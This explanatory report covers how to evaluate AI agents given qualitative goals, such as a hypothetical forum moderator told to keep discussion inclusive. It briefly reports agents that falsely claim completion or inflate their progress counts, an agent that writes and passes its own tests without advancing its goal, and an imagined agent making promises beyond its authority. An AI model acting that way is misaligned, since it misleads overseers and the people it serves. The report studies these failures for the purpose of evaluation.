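# Evaluating agents whose goals have no explicit test of success

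## What a goal without a test of success is

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal by choosing its own actions over many steps. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which reads the instruction and the results so far, decides what to do next, and calls tools that search files, run code or send messages. Evaluating an agent means judging from evidence whether it is meeting the goal people gave it.

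For some goals, it is easy to check whether an agent has succeeded. An agent that has to find a hundred matching files in a code repository has either found them or not. Other goals, such as reducing poverty, making a service friendlier or keeping a discussion inclusive, describe something worth having without specifying what counts as achieving it. These qualitative goals lack a satisfaction condition, a statement that determines, for any course of events, whether those events meet the goal.

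An invented example, figures included, illustrates the difficulty. A city runs an online forum where residents argue about bus routes, school closures and the budget. It has an agent moderate the forum, with the single instruction to keep the discussion inclusive. The agent reads every post and can hide posts, write privately to their authors, translate, open new threads and invite registered residents to join a thread. It cannot close accounts, and two city employees can reverse anything it does. The forum has 8,000 registered residents, who write about 1,500 posts a week.

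### A goal that carries its own test

It helps to look first at a goal with nothing vague about it. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, studied what they call quantitative goal persistence: whether an agent keeps working until an external verifier has confirmed a required number of distinct, valid items. Each task consists of an environment, an objective, a verifier $V$, a target count $N$ and a budget of steps. The agent submits items, and the verifier returns 1 for a valid item and 0 for an invalid one. If $D_t$ is the set of distinct items that the agent has submitted by step $t$, the run is complete if and only if

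$$|\{x \in D_t : V(x) = 1\}| \ge N.$$

In one family of tasks, the agent had to search copies of three software projects for files and other items that matched a given description, with a target of 10, 25, 50 or 100 items. The verifier had a list of the valid items, which the agent could not see.

Agents often fail even here. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, solved many of the tasks with a target of 50 but only three out of nine with a target of 100. Nine tasks are few, and newer models may well do better. For this report, it matters more that Cai and colleagues can describe the failures exactly. A false completion occurs when the agent claims to have finished while the verified count is still below $N$. Progress inflation occurs when the agent reports a higher count than the verifier has confirmed. An agent can also stop too early, or use up its budget resubmitting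 the same item. In every case, the agent's behaviour can be checked against a record that is independent of its own account.

The same formula is hard to apply to the forum agent because it is not clear what $x$ would be. A hidden insult, a translated post and a newcomer's first comment are all candidates for a unit of inclusiveness, but none is an obvious choice. There is also no verifier to accept or reject the candidates, and no number at which the discussion has become inclusive and the agent may stop. Even the notion of a false completion is hard to apply. If the agent writes in a weekly summary that the discussion was inclusive, the city may suspect that the claim is wrong, but it has no verified count to compare it with.

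Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies for early stopping rely on feedback from a verifier while the agent is working, so the remedies do not directly apply when only a human can judge progress, and only at the end. When an explicit count measures only part of success, they recommend a qualitative evaluation alongside it.

### Softgoals and what it means to satisfice them

Software engineers faced such goals long before language models existed. A client who orders a new system can usually list its functions. A credit card system, for example, must debit and credit accounts, charge interest and issue monthly statements. The client also wants the system to be secure, fast and easy to use. Engineers call these wishes non-functional requirements, and they are much harder to specify. The NFR framework, first proposed in 1992 and named after them, treats each one as a softgoal, meaning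 a goal with no clear-cut criterion for whether it has been met.

*The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering*, works through the credit card case. The developer starts with the requirement to maintain customer accounts with good security, and immediately faces the problem that people may understand "security" differently. The chapter also distinguishes qualities from the techniques that serve them. Nobody can directly implement a quality such as good response time, but a programmer can index the data, a technique that contributes to it. A tester can then confirm that the index exists, but this does not establish that the response time is good.

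A rule that hides every post containing a slur relates to inclusiveness in the same way. The city can check whether the forum agent follows the rule, and the rule probably helps, but an agent could follow it perfectly on a forum that half the city avoids. Techniques also have side effects on other softgoals. In the credit card case, asking customers for more identification helps keep accounts confidential but makes the system less friendly to use. For the forum agent, the conflict can arise within a single goal. Hiding angry posts may reassure one newcomer but silence a tenant who has good reason to be angry and whom an inclusive discussion should include.

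If a softgoal has no clear-cut criterion, calling it satisfied claims too much. The framework therefore borrows a word from Herbert Simon, the economist and theorist of decision-making, who used "satisficing" for the search for solutions that are good enough even if they are not the best. Meeting a non-functional requirement, the chapter observes, is often a matter of degree and not a true-or-false decision. In the framework's usage a softgoal counts as satisficed when there is enough evidence for it and little against it. With strong evidence against it and little in its favour, it counts as unsatisficeable. Weak or conflicting evidence may leave the decision to the stakeholders, the people with an interest in the result. (The framework also has rules for combining the labels of many softgoals, which become important when an evaluator has to reach a verdict.)

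Simon uses "satisficing" for finding a solution that is good enough, whereas the framework calls a qualitative goal satisficed when there is enough evidence that it has been met. The forum might be as inclusive as anyone could reasonably ask, but if nobody has checked, the goal is not yet satisficed. The goal might also count as satisficed in May and lose that status in June, when a survey reaches residents who had left without complaint, although nothing on the forum has changed. The definition leaves open how much evidence is enough, so somebody has to decide that and defend the decision.

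The framework was a tool for designers, which limits its use to an evaluator. The credit card developer weighs options for a system that has not been built, and records a judgement that, for example, comparing signatures is an acceptable way to authenticate users. The forum agent is already running, so evidence about it comes from what it did and what happened on the forum afterwards. Much of that evidence will be messier than a designer's expectation.

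### Reaching a state and keeping it

Vagueness aside, inclusiveness also differs from the search of the hundred files because it is an ongoing goal. The search ends once the agent has gone through the files, but the city wants its forum to stay inclusive.

Researchers who study agent systems have long had names for this difference. An achievement goal is to bring about some state, after which the agent can drop the goal, while a maintenance goal is to preserve a state. By 2008 researchers were using enough types of goal that van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, in *Goals in Agent Systems* (2008), set out to bring the common ones under a single definition. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, connect both types with everyday examples from a psychological theory of emotions. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the terms in which programmers describe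 these agents.) Opening a bottle corresponds to an achievement goal, since an agent can simply bring it about. Keeping healthy corresponds to a maintenance goal, since it requires repeated activity, but only when there is a need.

An agent that does nothing toward an achievement goal is failing, unless someone else has already done the work, but an agent with a maintenance goal may be right to do nothing for as long as the state holds. If the forum agent hides no posts for a week, that could mean it has stopped noticing hostility or that there was none, and an evaluator cannot tell which by counting its actions. Looking at the forum once doesn't settle much either, because the goal concerns a stretch of time. The evaluator has to ask how often the discussion lapsed, how badly, for how long and for whom, and whether it recovered. Someone must also choose the period to evaluate. A forum that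 is welcoming for eleven months and vicious in the month before a local election has a good yearly average, but has arguably failed when it mattered most.

Agents can also partly meet a goal. The computer scientist Yorke-Smith and his co-authors developed a deliberately non-binary measure of how complete a goal is. It covers both achievement goals (which they describe as goals of accomplishment) and maintenance goals (goals of monitoring), and it uses summaries of the resources and effects that belong to a goal. For a qualitative goal, the difficulty arises before anything is measured, because people disagree about which effects to include.

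A goal can come in degrees and still have a test of success. The city could ask that residents be able to reach the forum website in 99.5 per cent of all hours. This is a maintenance goal, and performance on it varies by degrees, but a log file shows the exact result. "Reduce poverty" also comes in degrees, but people dispute the scale, including whose poverty to count, what line to measure it against, and over how many years. "Keep the discussion inclusive" never ends, can be achieved to a greater or lesser degree, and has no agreed scale.

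### Why the question has become practical

For a long time, softgoals mostly guided human designers, who could work out what the goals meant as they worked. Now people give such goals to machines. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which language models work on shared goals over many days, the organisers told the models to reduce global poverty. An agent given this kind of instruction has to devise its own tasks as well as carry them out.

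In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built a small agent to see what happens when a goal has no test of success. They gave a pretrained language model tools for reading and writing files, and added a step in which the agent proposes its own task before starting work. The agent could keep notes in a file from one run to the next. They remark that a system prompt for such an agent might be as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

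The agent reliably followed long, detailed instructions. It failed on deliberately ambiguous tasks, sometimes because it gave up too early and sometimes because it did not explore its surroundings enough to work out what the user might mean. When it chose its own tasks, it solved them very well but chose poorly. Left alone over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers, all common exercises in language model training data. It sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded that the task was done. It adjusted its choices when a user commented on them, but later lost the comment because it had not stored it.

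Nachkov and colleagues report qualitative observations for this part of the work rather than a success rate, and write that evaluating agents that generate their own tasks "remains an open challenge". Their model had only about four billion parameters, so its clumsiness is weak evidence of how larger and newer models behave. But a better model would still be hard to evaluate, because an agent that writes its own tasks also, in effect, writes its own tests, and it can pass all of them without getting any nearer to the goal. The forum agent might decide that inclusiveness requires a weekly digest in four languages, and produce an excellent digest every week without making the discussion any more inclusive.

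### Conduct, state and contribution

Someone who asks whether the forum agent is "working" may be asking about its conduct (did it act in keeping with the goal?), the valued state (is the discussion actually inclusive?), or its contribution (if the discussion is inclusive, did the agent make it so?). In ordinary talk people mix up these questions, and they can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

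Suppose the city announces that it will close two schools, and discussion on the forum turns bitter. The agent answers new members promptly, asks people to reword insults and leaves fair criticism up, but many parents from the affected districts still stop posting. The agent has acted in keeping with its goal, yet the forum is not in the state the goal describes. An evaluator who looks only at the forum will blame the agent for the effects of the city's decision, and one who reads only the agent's log will report that nothing is wrong.

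Suppose that posts from a district that had hardly taken part in the forum double within a month, from 40 to 80 a week (invented figures). The discussion now includes people who were missing before, but the agent may have had nothing to do with the change, because a tenants' association held evening classes on using the forum that same month. Braubach and Pokahr's account of goals allows for this. A third party may fulfil an agent's goal, and an agent can hold some goals, such as wanting one's football team to win, without being able to do anything about them. This gives designers a reason to let an agent keep a goal while it waits, but it also means that a fulfilled goal gives an evaluator only weak evidence about the agent.

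An agent can also contribute without behaving well. The forum agent could draw in hesitant residents by promising each of them a personal reply from the mayor, which it has no authority to promise. More people would take part because of the agent, but few would say it had acted as the city intended. An agent may also contribute a great deal without the intended state being reached. After the school closures, the forum is less inclusive than it was a year earlier, but it might have been far less inclusive without the agent.

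Each question needs its own evidence. An evaluator can judge the agent's conduct from the record of what it did and what it knew at the time. To judge the state of the forum, the evaluator has to look at the discussion and at the people it is meant to include, including those who never post. To judge the agent's contribution, the evaluator has to compare the forum with how it would have been over the same months without the agent, which nobody can observe directly.

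With the hundred files, asking whether the desired result exists is nearly the same as asking whether the agent contributed to it. Only items that the agent submits can count, so once the verifier has accepted enough of them, the result exists and came through the agent's submissions. But even there, it can be unclear how much the model itself contributed. Cai and colleagues also ran their tasks with a controller, a layer of software around the model that records which items the agent has submitted, filters out duplicates and prevents it from stopping early. One small model, gpt-4.1-mini, completed 2.8 per cent of the repository tasks with the standard set-up and 72.2 per cent with the controller. Cai and colleagues report assisted and unassisted runs separately, because a completed task on its own does not show how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the software.

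## Why the conditions for success are hard to write down

An evaluator can assess the forum agent's conduct, the state of the forum or the agent's contribution to it, but each assessment depends on what counts as an inclusive discussion. Suppose a city employee tries to settle this by writing a satisfaction condition: every resident who wants to take part in a discussion can do so, and nobody drives them out of it with insults.

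The draft is sensible, but it has four problems. It does not settle cases that nobody has thought of, it covers a period with no natural end, it leaves out the other things the city wants from its forum, and it is one employee's standard. A better draft might fix one of these problems and still have the others.

### Words that no definition closes

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most words for things we observe have what he called open texture. According to Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a predicate $P$ has open texture if there could be an object $a$ such that neither the established use of $P$ nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether $P$ applies to $a$.

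Waismann's first example is a cat in the next room. Someone looks in, sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. If the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, we could not tell from past use of "cat" whether to call it an extraordinary cat or a new species. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, breaks the argument into two steps. We cannot conclusively verify that there is a cat next door because our definition of "cat" is incomplete, and the definition is incomplete because we can never finish describing a real thing. Some property we have not considered may always turn out to matter.

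Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres, which settles most cases. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could cure vagueness but not open texture, because nobody knows where the next doubt will come from. Shapiro and Roberts observe that doubt often arises when something people took for granted stops being true. "Mother" was a clear word as long as the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once medicine separated the two roles, people could not tell from the word's old use which woman was the real mother.

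The draft condition also relies on the assumption that people word their own opinions. Suppose residents start using software to write their posts, and one who reads little English approves a fluent paragraph that she only half understands. The city can rule that she has taken part or that she hasn't, or it can coin a new term for assisted participation. But the draft doesn't settle the case, so an evaluator who marks the agent down for hiding her post is making a new rule.

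Philosophers disagree about how widely Waismann's argument applies. Many exempt words such as "gold" because they expect science to settle their boundaries eventually. Ben-Yami objects in *Philosophical Investigations* that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. An evaluator does not need to resolve either dispute. Science will not discover the boundaries of "inclusive", and the written condition gives no answer for the half-understood post, whether no right answer exists or nobody has found it yet.

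The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart carried the idea into law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he begins by saying that a large society has to rely mainly on general standards because nobody can give each individual separate directions. The city is in the same position with 1,500 posts a week. Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) summarises his view that such a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. A car falls in the core, while roller skates and toy trucks fall in the penumbra. In a passage quoted by Bix, Hart writes that in the penumbra "there are reasons both for and against our use" of the word.

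Ogleznev points out that Hart's cases are known fringe cases, whereas Waismann had barely imaginable ones in mind. Hart's kind will cause trouble far more often for someone drafting a condition. But a condition that settled every case in advance would decide many of them without knowledge of the circumstances. Bix reports that Hart considered open texture an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its drafters could not foresee.

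On Hart's view, as restated in Harvard University's *legal theory* materials, a judge can apply the word "vehicle" directly to its standard instances and has to consult the rule's purpose only in the "penumbra" of borderline cases. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought even the standard instances were insecure. According to Schauer, he insisted that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. An example from the forum supports Fuller. A user might write a post reporting a slur that a neighbour shouted at her, and the post would look like a clear instance of an insult because it contains the slur. An agent that hides it follows the rule against insults but silences the person the rule was meant to protect. An evaluator has to know the rule's purpose to see the mistake.

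Waismann and Hart explain why it may be unclear whether a word applies to a new case. People also keep disputing whether some words apply to familiar cases, even when they know all the facts. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, explains why with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The title goes to the team that plays best, but there are no points or official judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions. They all mean "the side that plays the game best", but they rank the elements of good play differently.

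Gallie sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The concept credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex.
3. People can describe it in rival ways that put its parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement is open, in that changing circumstances may modify it in ways nobody can prescribe or predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
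6. All the parties derive their use from an original exemplar whose authority they acknowledge.
7. It is at least plausible that their continuing competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

The first five define such a concept. Gallie added the last two to distinguish it from a confusion in which people use one word for two different things without noticing. Democracy is one of his real examples. Some people take it to mean mainly a majority's power to choose and remove governments, some the equal chance of every citizen to reach office, and some the continuous participation of citizens in political life. Social justice is another example, and it bears directly on a goal such as "reduce poverty". Some people base it on what people have earned, and others on what everyone who co-operates needs for a decent life.

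"Inclusive" meets the first four conditions fairly easily. It is a term of praise, and residents could rank civility, freedom to post and the presence of hesitant groups in any order. Whether it meets the exemplar condition is more doubtful. Residents may have the open town meeting in mind, but some may never have heard of one. Gallie admits that none of his examples fits his conditions perfectly, while Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, defends the exemplar condition against interpreters who play it down. If residents share no exemplar, they may be talking about different things, and the city could end the quarrel by giving each thing its own name, but if they do share one, a sharper definition will not end the argument. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, makes this last point about medical education, where faculty argue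 over "professionalism" with passion and evidence and rarely agree.

### A record that always stops too soon

The draft condition implies that the discussion must always be inclusive. Even if everyone agreed on what the words mean, so that "the discussion is inclusive" was clearly true or false at any given time, the evaluator would only have a record of the past, and the goal also covers the future.

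Computer scientists meet this problem in runtime verification, the practice of checking a running program against a formal condition. They treat a run as an unending sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that meet the condition. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happen. Once it has happened, no continuation can repair the run. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proposed a formal definition of liveness. In the notation of Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, with $\Sigma^*$ for the set of finite records and $\Sigma^\omega$ for the set of unending runs, $L$ is a liveness property if

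$$\forall \sigma \in \Sigma^* \;\; \exists \rho \in \Sigma^\omega : \; \sigma \cdot \rho \in L.$$

In words, however badly things have gone so far, there is some future that would still satisfy the property.

Let $p$ mean that discussion on the city's forum is inclusive. "Always $p$" is a safety property. One hostile evening refutes it, but even a hundred good weeks cannot confirm it, because the next week may be bad. "Eventually $p$" is a liveness property, which the first inclusive discussion confirms. Until then, no record can refute it, because that discussion may still happen. Neither property quite matches what the city means, since a reasonable goal for a forum allows $p$ to lapse but requires it to return after each lapse.

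No finite record of the forum can show whether it meets that goal. Whatever the record contains, the discussion could afterwards stay inclusive forever, which would meet the goal, or stay hostile forever, which would fail it.

Researchers call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite series of further events could still produce a definite verdict. "Always $p$" and "eventually $p$" are monitorable, but the recovery goal is not. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed using four verdicts, so that a monitor can give a provisional answer when it has no definite one: true, false, presumably true and presumably false.

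| Goal | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? | Verdict while the matter is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $p$ | Yes | No | Presumably true |
| Eventually $p$ | No | Yes | Presumably false |
| Whenever $p$ lapses, it later returns | No | No | Presumably true while $p$ holds, presumably false during a lapse |
| Whenever $p$ lapses, it returns within 48 hours | Yes | No | Presumably true while $p$ holds, presumably false during a lapse |

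The provisional verdicts do not overstate what is known, but for the recovery goal they describe only the forum's current state. A forum that has never lapsed and one that has just recovered for the fiftieth time both receive the verdict "presumably true".

The usual fix, shown in the last row of the table, is to add a deadline. If the city requires every lapse to end within 48 hours (an invented figure), a 49-hour lapse permanently violates the goal, which makes the recovery goal a safety property. But a forum that keeps alternating 47 hours of hostility with one hour of calm always meets the deadline, despite being hostile about 98 per cent of the time. The deadline also ignores how bad a lapse was and whom it hurt. Someone who leaves in the second hour may never come back, even if the tone recovers by the evening, while a 49-hour lapse over a holiday counts as a failure even though hardly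 anyone is reading.

Alternatively, the city can evaluate only one calendar year. The record is then complete, and each of these conditions can be checked. But a lapse that begins on 31 December counts as unrepaired if the repair comes a few hours later, in the new year, and the result for one year is only evidence about whether a continuing goal is being met.

Alpern and Schneider also showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. So even a precise condition about the forum over time has a part that a finite record could refute and a part that no finite record could, although either may be trivial. An evaluator can look for the second kind in a draft. For example, the employee wrote that every resident who wants to take part can do so, but didn't say when, so an agent that has held a resident's post for review for three weeks has not yet violated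 the condition.

### Other goals that pull the other way

The city also wants its forum to be accurate, to respect privacy and to allow criticism of the city. The draft mentions none of these, and inclusiveness can undermine any of them.

A small example from requirements engineering shows how much a choice can depend on the balance between goals. Van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* describes a meeting scheduler that has to find out when people are free. It can ask them by email, read their electronic diaries, or use default assumptions, such as that people are available on working days. Email gives the most accurate answers but is slower and bothers people more. Van Lamsweerde gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, speed 0.3, and 0.1 each to avoiding rescheduling and to not bothering participants. With his estimated scores, email comes first at 0.73, followed by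 the diaries at 0.55 and the defaults at 0.46.

If we swap the two largest weights, so that speed counts for 0.5 and accuracy for 0.3, the same scores put the diaries first with 0.67, then email with 0.65 and the defaults with 0.64. Both sets of weights are reasonable, the original for an annual conference and the new one for a meeting this afternoon about a burst pipe. The matrix is for choosing one design, so it has to use a single set of weights for every meeting. An agent that decides case by case can weigh the criteria differently each time, and an evaluator has to judge whether it weighed them correctly.

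Whenever the forum agent translates a post, it must choose between publishing the translation at once, which lets more residents join in while the discussion is still going on, and waiting for a city employee to check it. On the evening before a council vote, a day's delay shuts out everyone who needs the translation. In a thread about the dose of a medicine, an error could injure someone, and a day's delay may do little harm. The employee could add both cases to the draft conditions for success, but they wouldn't settle what the agent should do with a thread about a vaccine dose on the evening before the clinic opens, when an error could injure someone and a day's delay would shut out the residents who need the translation.

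Whoever drafts the conditions would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for inclusion, and no single trade-off suits the vote, the medicine and the vaccine. More exact wording would not help here, because the words may all be clear already.

### Whose standard applies

Even if the residents agree that a discussion is inclusive when people feel welcome to join in, they can still disagree about which people to count. Suppose a survey finds that 850 of the 1,000 residents who post regularly feel welcome, but only 2,800 of the other 7,000 registered residents do. The forum then succeeds with 85 per cent of its regular users but about 46 per cent of everyone registered. Neither figure includes residents who never registered. Nobody disputes the survey or the wording of its question. The regulars think the people who use a forum should judge it, and their critics reply that this counts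 only the people whom the forum already suits.

The choice affects what the agent should do. The agent would protect the regulars' existing habits if it were trying to satisfy them, but it might have to change those habits to satisfy the rest.

Gallie thought it impossible to find a general principle for deciding which of two rival uses of a contested concept is best, but he denied that this makes the argument irrational. In his example of a sports championship, a wavering supporter of one team watches a rival play, recognises a quality he already valued in the exemplar, and changes sides. More loyal supporters keep their allegiance but admit that the performance counted for something. On this account, evidence can have force without compelling everyone to agree. A resident's account of why she stopped posting might convert one council member and leave another unpersuaded but less certain.

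An evaluator can collect such accounts and report how the forum does under each standard. Someone with the authority to choose between the standards, presumably the council, should do so. Its authority lets it set the agent's target but does not prove that people who prefer another standard are wrong. Gallie expected people who recognise a concept as essentially contested to argue better about it, because they would treat a rival use as a lasting source of criticism of their own. This is a reason to keep reporting how the forum does under the standard that the council rejected.

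### The objection that a softgoal is an unfinished requirement

Some requirements engineers would be more optimistic about writing down the conditions for success. Van Lamsweerde holds that goals should be measurable and that softgoals often aren't, so he adds to each a "fit criterion" that quantifies how far the system must satisfy it. A schedule, for example, counts as convenient if it fits the commitments of at least 90 per cent of the people invited.

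Li, Horkoff and colleagues, in *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology*, make the case more systematically. They regard softgoals as a useful way to record what a client first asks for, which may be vague whether it concerns a function or a quality. Analysis then turns the vague wish for a quality into a requirement of the form

$$Q(S) : R,$$

which means that for every subject $x$ of type $S$, the value $Q(x)$ lies in the region $R$. "The product shall return search results in an acceptable time" first becomes "processing time (file search): acceptable", and then "processing time (file search): at most 8 seconds".

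Some requirements are too strict to meet or depend on who is judging. Li and colleagues provide three operators for these requirements. Universality sets the share of cases in which a requirement must hold, gradability sets how nearly it must hold in each case, and agreement sets the share of observers who must accept that it holds. For example, the requirement that an interface appeal to callers and supervisors becomes a requirement that 80 per cent of them agree that it is appealing.

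They tried this on 370 requirements from 15 software projects, which they broke down into 481 statements. They classed 333 of the statements as measurable, 143 as vague and 86 as impossible to satisfy in practice, with some statements in more than one class. For one of the projects, a meeting scheduler, they rewrote all 58 quality goals in their notation. This is good evidence that the notation can express the requirements of ordinary software projects, but it does not show that a client would accept a rewritten goal as the one they had in mind.

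The forum goal can go through the same procedure. One invented result is that in at least 95 per cent of the weeks of a year, at least 80 per cent of the registered residents who answer a survey must agree that the discussion is inclusive. The gain is considerable. Anyone can now find out whether the forum has failed. The employee has had to say whom to ask, how often, and how much failure to tolerate, and has had to separate a tolerance for bad weeks from a tolerance for dissatisfied residents, which a phrase like "mostly inclusive" would run together. (Whether 80 per cent is the right threshold is a further question.)

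The restatement helps most with the problem of time. With a fixed year and a required share of weeks, we can tell from the record by 31 December whether the goal was met. But a percentage, like a yearly average, ignores when the failures happen. Li and colleagues give a relaxed target for a website of 99.5 per cent availability over a year, which permits almost 44 hours of failure in a row.

The survey does not settle what "inclusive" means, because its question still contains the word and each respondent interprets it in their own way. The restated interface requirement has the same problem with "appealing". The city could replace the word altogether, as Li and colleagues do when they replace "intuitive" with the requirement that 80 per cent of new users can operate the system without training. This requirement is clear, but it does not mean the same thing as "intuitive", since one can sensibly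 ask whether a system that meets it is intuitive. It also still has open texture, because unforeseen cases will arise in which it is unclear whether "operate" or "training" applies.

Researchers have barely addressed conflicts between goals. Li and colleagues consider it indispensable to have links that show how one element of a system helps or hurts a quality, but they leave integrating those links with their notation to future work. Ten years earlier, after about twenty industrial projects, van Lamsweerde had written in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that the lack of simple yet precise ways to reason about partly satisfied goals was a significant problem in practice. A weighted sum is one answer, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and the right ones vary from case to case.

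To use the agreement operator, the analyst must name the observers whose standard applies. This makes the dispute over whose standard to use explicit, but the operator cannot settle it. In the invented survey, "80 per cent of regular posters" passes and "80 per cent of registered residents" fails, though both are well-formed requirements.

The objection is therefore right about goals such as an acceptable search time, where there is little left to argue about once somebody has named a number. For inclusiveness, the restated requirement is better understood as a second goal that the city has chosen as a substitute for the original. The city should adopt something like it but also keep the original wording. A resident who complains that the forum passes its survey and still shuts people out is appealing to the original goal, and an evaluator who has only the restatement would have to dismiss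 the complaint.

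## Writing a definition and setting a standard

The city needs a substitute goal that someone can check. Whoever writes it has to define "inclusive" for the evaluation and decide how much inclusiveness is enough. The employee's survey target set only the standard, because each respondent decided what the word meant.

### From a word to observable things

Social scientists have long measured concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy and ideology. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described how to get from a disputed word to a measurement. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted Adcock and Collier's framework to AI systems that generate text or images. The framework has four levels. The background concept is everything that people mean by the word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition chosen from those meanings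 and tied to things an observer can find. Measurement instruments are procedures, such as surveys, scoring rules or classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories), that produce values. The measurements are those values.

Their main example is an evaluator who wants to know how much demeaning text a language model writes about social groups. At first, "demeaning" covers every group and every sense of the word. The evaluator narrows it by choosing some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and a definition, such as text that has dehumanizing or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers could still disagree about which associations are offensive, so the evaluator looks to sociolinguistics, social psychology and other fields for patterns of language that mark such text. Examples are equating a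 group with an animal, an object or a disease, and calling for people to treat its members like animals.

The evaluator then defines an indicator for each pattern, which is a variable that captures one observable part of the concept. Here the indicator is the number of times the pattern occurs in one output of the model. If $n_j(y)$ is that number for pattern $j$ and output $y$, the amount of demeaning text in a set of outputs $Y$ is

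$$D(Y) = \sum_{y \in Y} \sum_j n_j(y).$$

This completes the definition, but the evaluator still needs an instrument for counting the patterns. If people will mark them, the evaluator has to choose among sociolinguists, members of the groups and cheaper crowdworkers, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run pilot studies to find where the annotators disagree. The evaluator also has to decide which outputs to sample.

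The sum is part of the definition, and somebody could reasonably object to it. It gives every occurrence the same weight, so ten mild comparisons count as worse than one vile one.

### Why definitions and instruments need separate arguments

A measurement can go wrong because of its definition or its instrument, and the remedies differ. If none of the patterns covers common slurs, the definition is incomplete, and more careful counting will not fix it. If a bug leaves one pattern out of the sum, the definition may be fine, and a programmer has to correct the code.

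Technical skill doesn't help much in finding gaps in a definition. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, members of the groups point out that the patterns omit calling people with disabilities "inspirational", which an outsider could easily take for a compliment. The taxonomy behind the patterns comes from *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), which classes a sentence that calls bisexual people "messed up" as demeaning because it stigmatizes them as immoral, dangerous or deviant. A definition limited to comparisons with animals or objects would miss that sentence.

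A written definition also lets more people join the argument. Residents can say whether an inclusive discussion has to reach people who never registered, but few can work out from a classifier's code how its developers answered that question. Without a written definition, the people who operate the instrument may make up their own. Wallach and colleagues make this criticism of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype, so one worker could count a factually true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another did not.

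Without a definition, it is also unclear what would make a measurement correct. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of "hate speech", which can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. If someone writes on the city's forum that immigrants have no business commenting on the budget, the post denies people standing but doesn't promote violence. A classifier that lets it through is correct only under the first meaning, so evaluators can't test validity, which is whether a measurement reflects its concept, without knowing which meaning was chosen.

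The case for this separation rests on worked examples rather than an experiment, and the separation is incomplete in practice. Wallach and colleagues expect cost and feasibility to lead evaluators to revise their definitions. That is sensible, but evaluators can end up defining inclusiveness as whatever the forum's software already counts. A written record at least lets others see when this has happened. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a form for the record, called a concept spec, and a worksheet of criteria for judging it.

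### Who should take part, and how a value becomes a requirement

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) surveys how designers can build values such as privacy and safety into technology. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. The forum's direct stakeholders include the residents who post and the two employees who can reverse the agent's decisions. A shopkeeper who has never opened the forum is an indirect stakeholder if the council closes her street to cars after a long thread in favour of the idea.

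Van de Poel suggests that stakeholders examine their values together, rather than leaving designers or their clients to decide alone. He doesn't think designers should simply adopt whatever values stakeholders express, because some people find it important to treat others differently by race or gender, and that doesn't make discrimination valuable. If stakeholders negotiate instead of examining their values, the powerful may get their way while marginalised people and future generations go unheard. On the forum, the 1,000 regulars are easy to find and used to arguing, so an open meeting about the definition would probably produce the one they prefer.

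The participants can accept the same requirements for different reasons. Van de Poel, borrowing from John Rawls, calls this an overlapping consensus. A regular may want newcomers to get answers because this keeps threads active, and a tenants' association may want the same because its members have felt ignored.

There is less guidance on how to run such a process. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports that earlier work often consulted psychologists or linguists, but little of it shows how community members can turn their own experience into a definition. Wallach and colleagues warn that people may feel excluded if an evaluator consults them only after writing the definition, even if the evaluator then takes their criticism seriously.

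Participants have to turn a value into something specific. Van de Poel's tool for this is the values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is what respecting the value means in a particular setting, and a requirement is what the technology must do to comply. In IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, one norm for the value of autonomy is to refrain from manipulating users' decisions. Norms like this lead to requirements that the system always reveal the different options, give information about them and show their pros and cons.

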